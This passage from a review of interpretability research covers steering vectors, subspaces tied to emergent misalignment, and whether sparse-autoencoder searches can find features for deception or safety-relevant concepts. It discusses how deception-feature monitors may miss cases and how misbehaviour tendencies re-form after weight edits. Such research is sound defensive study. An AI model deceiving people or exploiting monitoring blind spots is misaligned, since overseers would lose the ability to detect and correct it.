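Nadaf removed the shared subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, which reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the shared subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers. These results are strong evidence that the subspace matters in this model, but removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. Editing the weights after training did not eliminate the tendency to misbehave, and after one such edit the activity that carried this tendency formed again within the cleared subspace.

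Even when directions for a behaviour are close, steering with them may not work. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) derived vectors meant to make models report honestly what had influenced their answers. In Qwen3.5 9B, the vectors for different kinds of influence had cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64, far above chance, but steering with them did not change the model's behaviour.

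Higher cosines do not guarantee transfer either. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its activations. It tested whether vectors derived from one prompt format worked on prompts in another, and counted a pair as a dissociation if the cosine was above 0.80 but the accuracy after transfer was below 0.40. Dissociation rates ranged from 35% to 78% across models. Hard tasks account for much of the dissociation, because their vectors can be close and still fail. After controlling for task, cosine explained at most another 1.1% of the variance in accuracy.

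Models with similar sets of directions can also behave differently. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) used representational similarity analysis to compare the directions for 21 emotions in several models. The distances between emotions in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 had a rank correlation of 0.81, but the two models were at opposite extremes on measures of how readily they gave way to users and followed procedures.

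A test of transfer also needs controls, because adding almost any large vector to a model's activations can change its behaviour. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares each direction with a random one, an orthogonal one, and one from the wrong layer or source model. It counts an effect as specific only if every control has less than half the effect. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses random directions and directions computed from shuffled labels as controls. Its persona vectors for traits such as sycophancy had three to ten times the effect of these controls.

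### What a search leaves out

A search near a known feature can seem successful and still miss half of the relevant features. Suppose a dictionary has 100,000 features, and steering with any of 40 of them would change how often a model deceives people. A researcher tests the 50 nearest neighbours of a known deception feature and finds that 20 have this effect. She then extends the search to 1,000 neighbours and finds ten more.

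| Hypothetical search | Effective features found | Precision | Recall | Texts needed at 900 per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 nearest neighbours | 20 | 40% | 50% | 45,000 |
| 1,000 nearest neighbours | 30 | 3% | 75% | 900,000 |
| Whole dictionary | 40 | 0.04% | 100% | 90 million |

The smaller search is a thousand times as efficient as testing features at random. But the researcher sees only the 20 successes and 30 failures, and can't calculate recall without knowing how many effective features are outside the search. Droste and colleagues could measure recall between layers only because they had ablated every candidate.

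Random sampling would probably not reveal what the smaller search missed. That search leaves 20 effective features among 99,950 others, so a random sample of 1,000 has only about an 18% chance of including one. The researcher would probably find none and might wrongly conclude that the search was complete. If the model also had ten ways of deceiving people that no dictionary feature captured, the researcher would have found only 20 of 50, and even testing the whole dictionary would not reveal those ten.

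Many of the features that the search misses could be forms of the same behaviour that lie far from the known feature. Misalignment from insecure code is far from misalignment from bad advice, and truth probes trained on ordinary statements largely miss sycophantic lying. Starting from several known features, drawn from different situations, should help, but only with forms of the behaviour that someone has already observed.

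A dictionary can lack a feature for a concept because the concept is rare. Templeton and colleagues found that in a dictionary with N working features, a concept had an even chance of getting its own feature if it occurred roughly once per N tokens. Only about 12 million of the features in their largest dictionary fired in a sample of ten million tokens, so a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would probably be missing. They also trained the dictionaries without any text in the chat format that Sonnet uses with people. The model may still represent a concept that has no feature of its own, since several broader features may represent it together. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together represent New York City.

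An SAE's settings also affect how many safety features it contains. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on one MLP layer of Qwen2.5-3B and counted the features that responded to politics, pornography, violence or terrorism. A feature counted if it fired on enough texts about the concept and rarely enough on versions rewritten to leave it out. An SAE that allowed 20 active features at a time had 366 such features, and one that allowed 200 had 1,160. The SAE that allowed 2,000 had none, so no search method could have found such a feature in it.

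Some behaviors may have no single feature. Kazei searched the whole SAE dictionary for a feature that marked confabulation, meaning confident wrong answers, and found only features for topics, phrasing and answer format. Kazei suggests that the model confabulates when it attempts an answer as usual but lacks the fact. Alternatively, the SAE may have missed such a feature, because it captured only about half the variance of these activations and was trained on a version of the model without chat training.

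### The called-shot objection

The blog post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* accepts that SAEs find many interpretable features, but raises a more general doubt about whether their dictionaries can find a particular feature that someone names in advance. Finding something relevant to safety among millions of features is easy, but it is much harder to be sure of finding the one that matters.

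As a rough test, the author took 22 safety-related features that Anthropic had listed from its million-feature dictionary and looked for counterparts in the list from the 34-million-feature dictionary. Only seven had a counterpart. Those without one included features for betrayal, phishing and spying on people. The author concludes that SAEs do not find a consistent set of features, so whether they find an important one could depend on the random seed.

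A commenter replied that Anthropic's lists were probably incomplete, and was 80% confident that the larger dictionary contained counterparts for at least some of the missing features. The author conceded that this was plausible, but pointed out that some pairs matched so neatly that the lists didn't look like random samples. Neighbour search could settle this dispute. Both dictionaries describe the same layer, so someone with the weights could find the nearest neighbour in the larger dictionary for each of the 22 features and check whether the two fire on the same texts.

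Another reply was that an SAE learns whatever its training text contains. The commenter's group had trained one on chess data and found only chess features, so the commenter suggested that researchers looking for safety features use text rich in safety-related concepts. Weng and colleagues later did this and labelled 1,758 features. Their success supports using this method for harms that people can already describe and collect examples of, but gives less reason to expect it to find a form of deception that nobody has thought to include in the text.

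Commenters also disagreed about how large SAEs need to be. One estimated that a model with 70 billion parameters might need around 500 million features to represent what it had memorised, and doubted that larger SAEs would ever capture them all. Another thought that far smaller dictionaries could be enough if the goal was only to control a few traits. A researcher can steer a model towards honesty with one feature that works, but to rule out deception they would need to find every feature that could produce it.

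The post also questions how well features work as alarms. By the author's reading of Anthropic's graph, fewer than a tenth of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's activations were strong enough for the name to fit, and a typical activation had nothing to do with the bridge. An alarm based on a deception feature might likewise go off constantly at a low threshold and miss real cases at a high one. A commenter replied that strong activations affect the model's output more than weak ones, which makes the name more reasonable but doesn't settle where to set the threshold.
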